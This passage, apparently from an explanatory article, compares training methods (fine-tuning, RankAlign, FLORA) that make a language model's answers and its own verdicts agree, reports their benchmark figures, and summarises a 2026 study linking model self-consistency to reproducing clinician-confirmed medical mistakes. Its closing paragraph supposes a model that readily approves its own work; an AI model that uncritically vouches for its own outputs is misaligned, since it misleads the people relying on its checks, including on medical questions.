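FLORA then trains the generator's corrected score to follow the validator's ranking, the opposite direction from RankAlign. It also trains on labelled answers, so it needs human or automatic marking. Rodriguez and colleagues report gains over the next-best method of up to 7.3 points in generator AUROC and 27 points in correlation. Both of the largest gains were for Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, where AUROC reached 94.2 and correlation reached 76.3.

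The gains were not universal. On the same programming problems, ordinary fine-tuning gave Qwen3.5 9B an AUROC of 94.1, compared with 88.9 for the better version of FLORA. The choice of version also matters. On instruction following, Gemma 2 9B scored 60.8 with the version in which the model is asked for wrong answers, compared with 78.2 without training.

FLORA's results concern how well a model scores responses it is given. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show an effect on the single answer the model would normally write. They also did not test lettered options, so it is unknown whether FLORA removes mismatches.

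### Agreement on the wrong answer

Like steering, training can produce agreement by turning a correct free answer into a wrong one. Randomising the labels stops a validator from agreeing regardless of the answer's content, but a model that consistently treats Sydney as Australia's capital will still pass every such test. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy separately from agreement.

| Method | Direction of training | Safeguard or check | Outcome |
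|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on consistent pairs | Both forms learn from pairs that agree | Separate scores for written answers and verdicts | Both improved on average |
| RankAlign | Validator follows generator | Separate accuracy measures for both | Little loss on some tasks, large losses on others |
| FLORA | Generator follows validator | Labelled answers, and no training pairs that contradict the labels | Generator usually improved, validator changed little or improved |

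RankAlign can raise agreement while making answers worse. On TriviaQA, it raised Gemma 2 2B's correlation from 19.4 to 56.8, but the share of correct answers that the validator accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%. The generator's mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second, also fell, from 52.8 to 9.6. RankAlign did little harm to the Llama models' generators on the same questions.

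FLORA's safeguards worked better. Validator accuracy rose by 11 to 17 points on programming problems. On questions about categories, such as whether a lamp is furniture, it fell by 0.6 to 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

Average accuracy can still hide errors that have spread. Counting how many questions moved from each cell of the four-cell table to each of the others would reveal them.

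More consistent models are not necessarily more reliable. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model was asked to produce something with a stated property, then to judge in another prompt whether its output had that property. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became correct, and then answer it.

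The researchers compared these consistency scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. They covered 440 combinations of model and medical concept, and adjusted for accuracy on a standard medical exam. More consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake for each 0.1 increase in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

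This association appears only in comparisons between models (p = 0.036). Within a single model, mistakes were not significantly more common on the concepts it handled more consistently (p = 0.66). The evidence therefore rests largely on comparing ten models, which also differ in many other ways. Much of the effect came from one test, in which models judged correct answers with incomplete reasoning. The study is observational, so it can't show that training a model to be more consistent would cause more mistakes.

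Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that readily approves its own work would look consistent on many of these tests, and might also approve medical mistakes. Repeating the comparison with the randomised labels from 2023 would help show which of the two matters.
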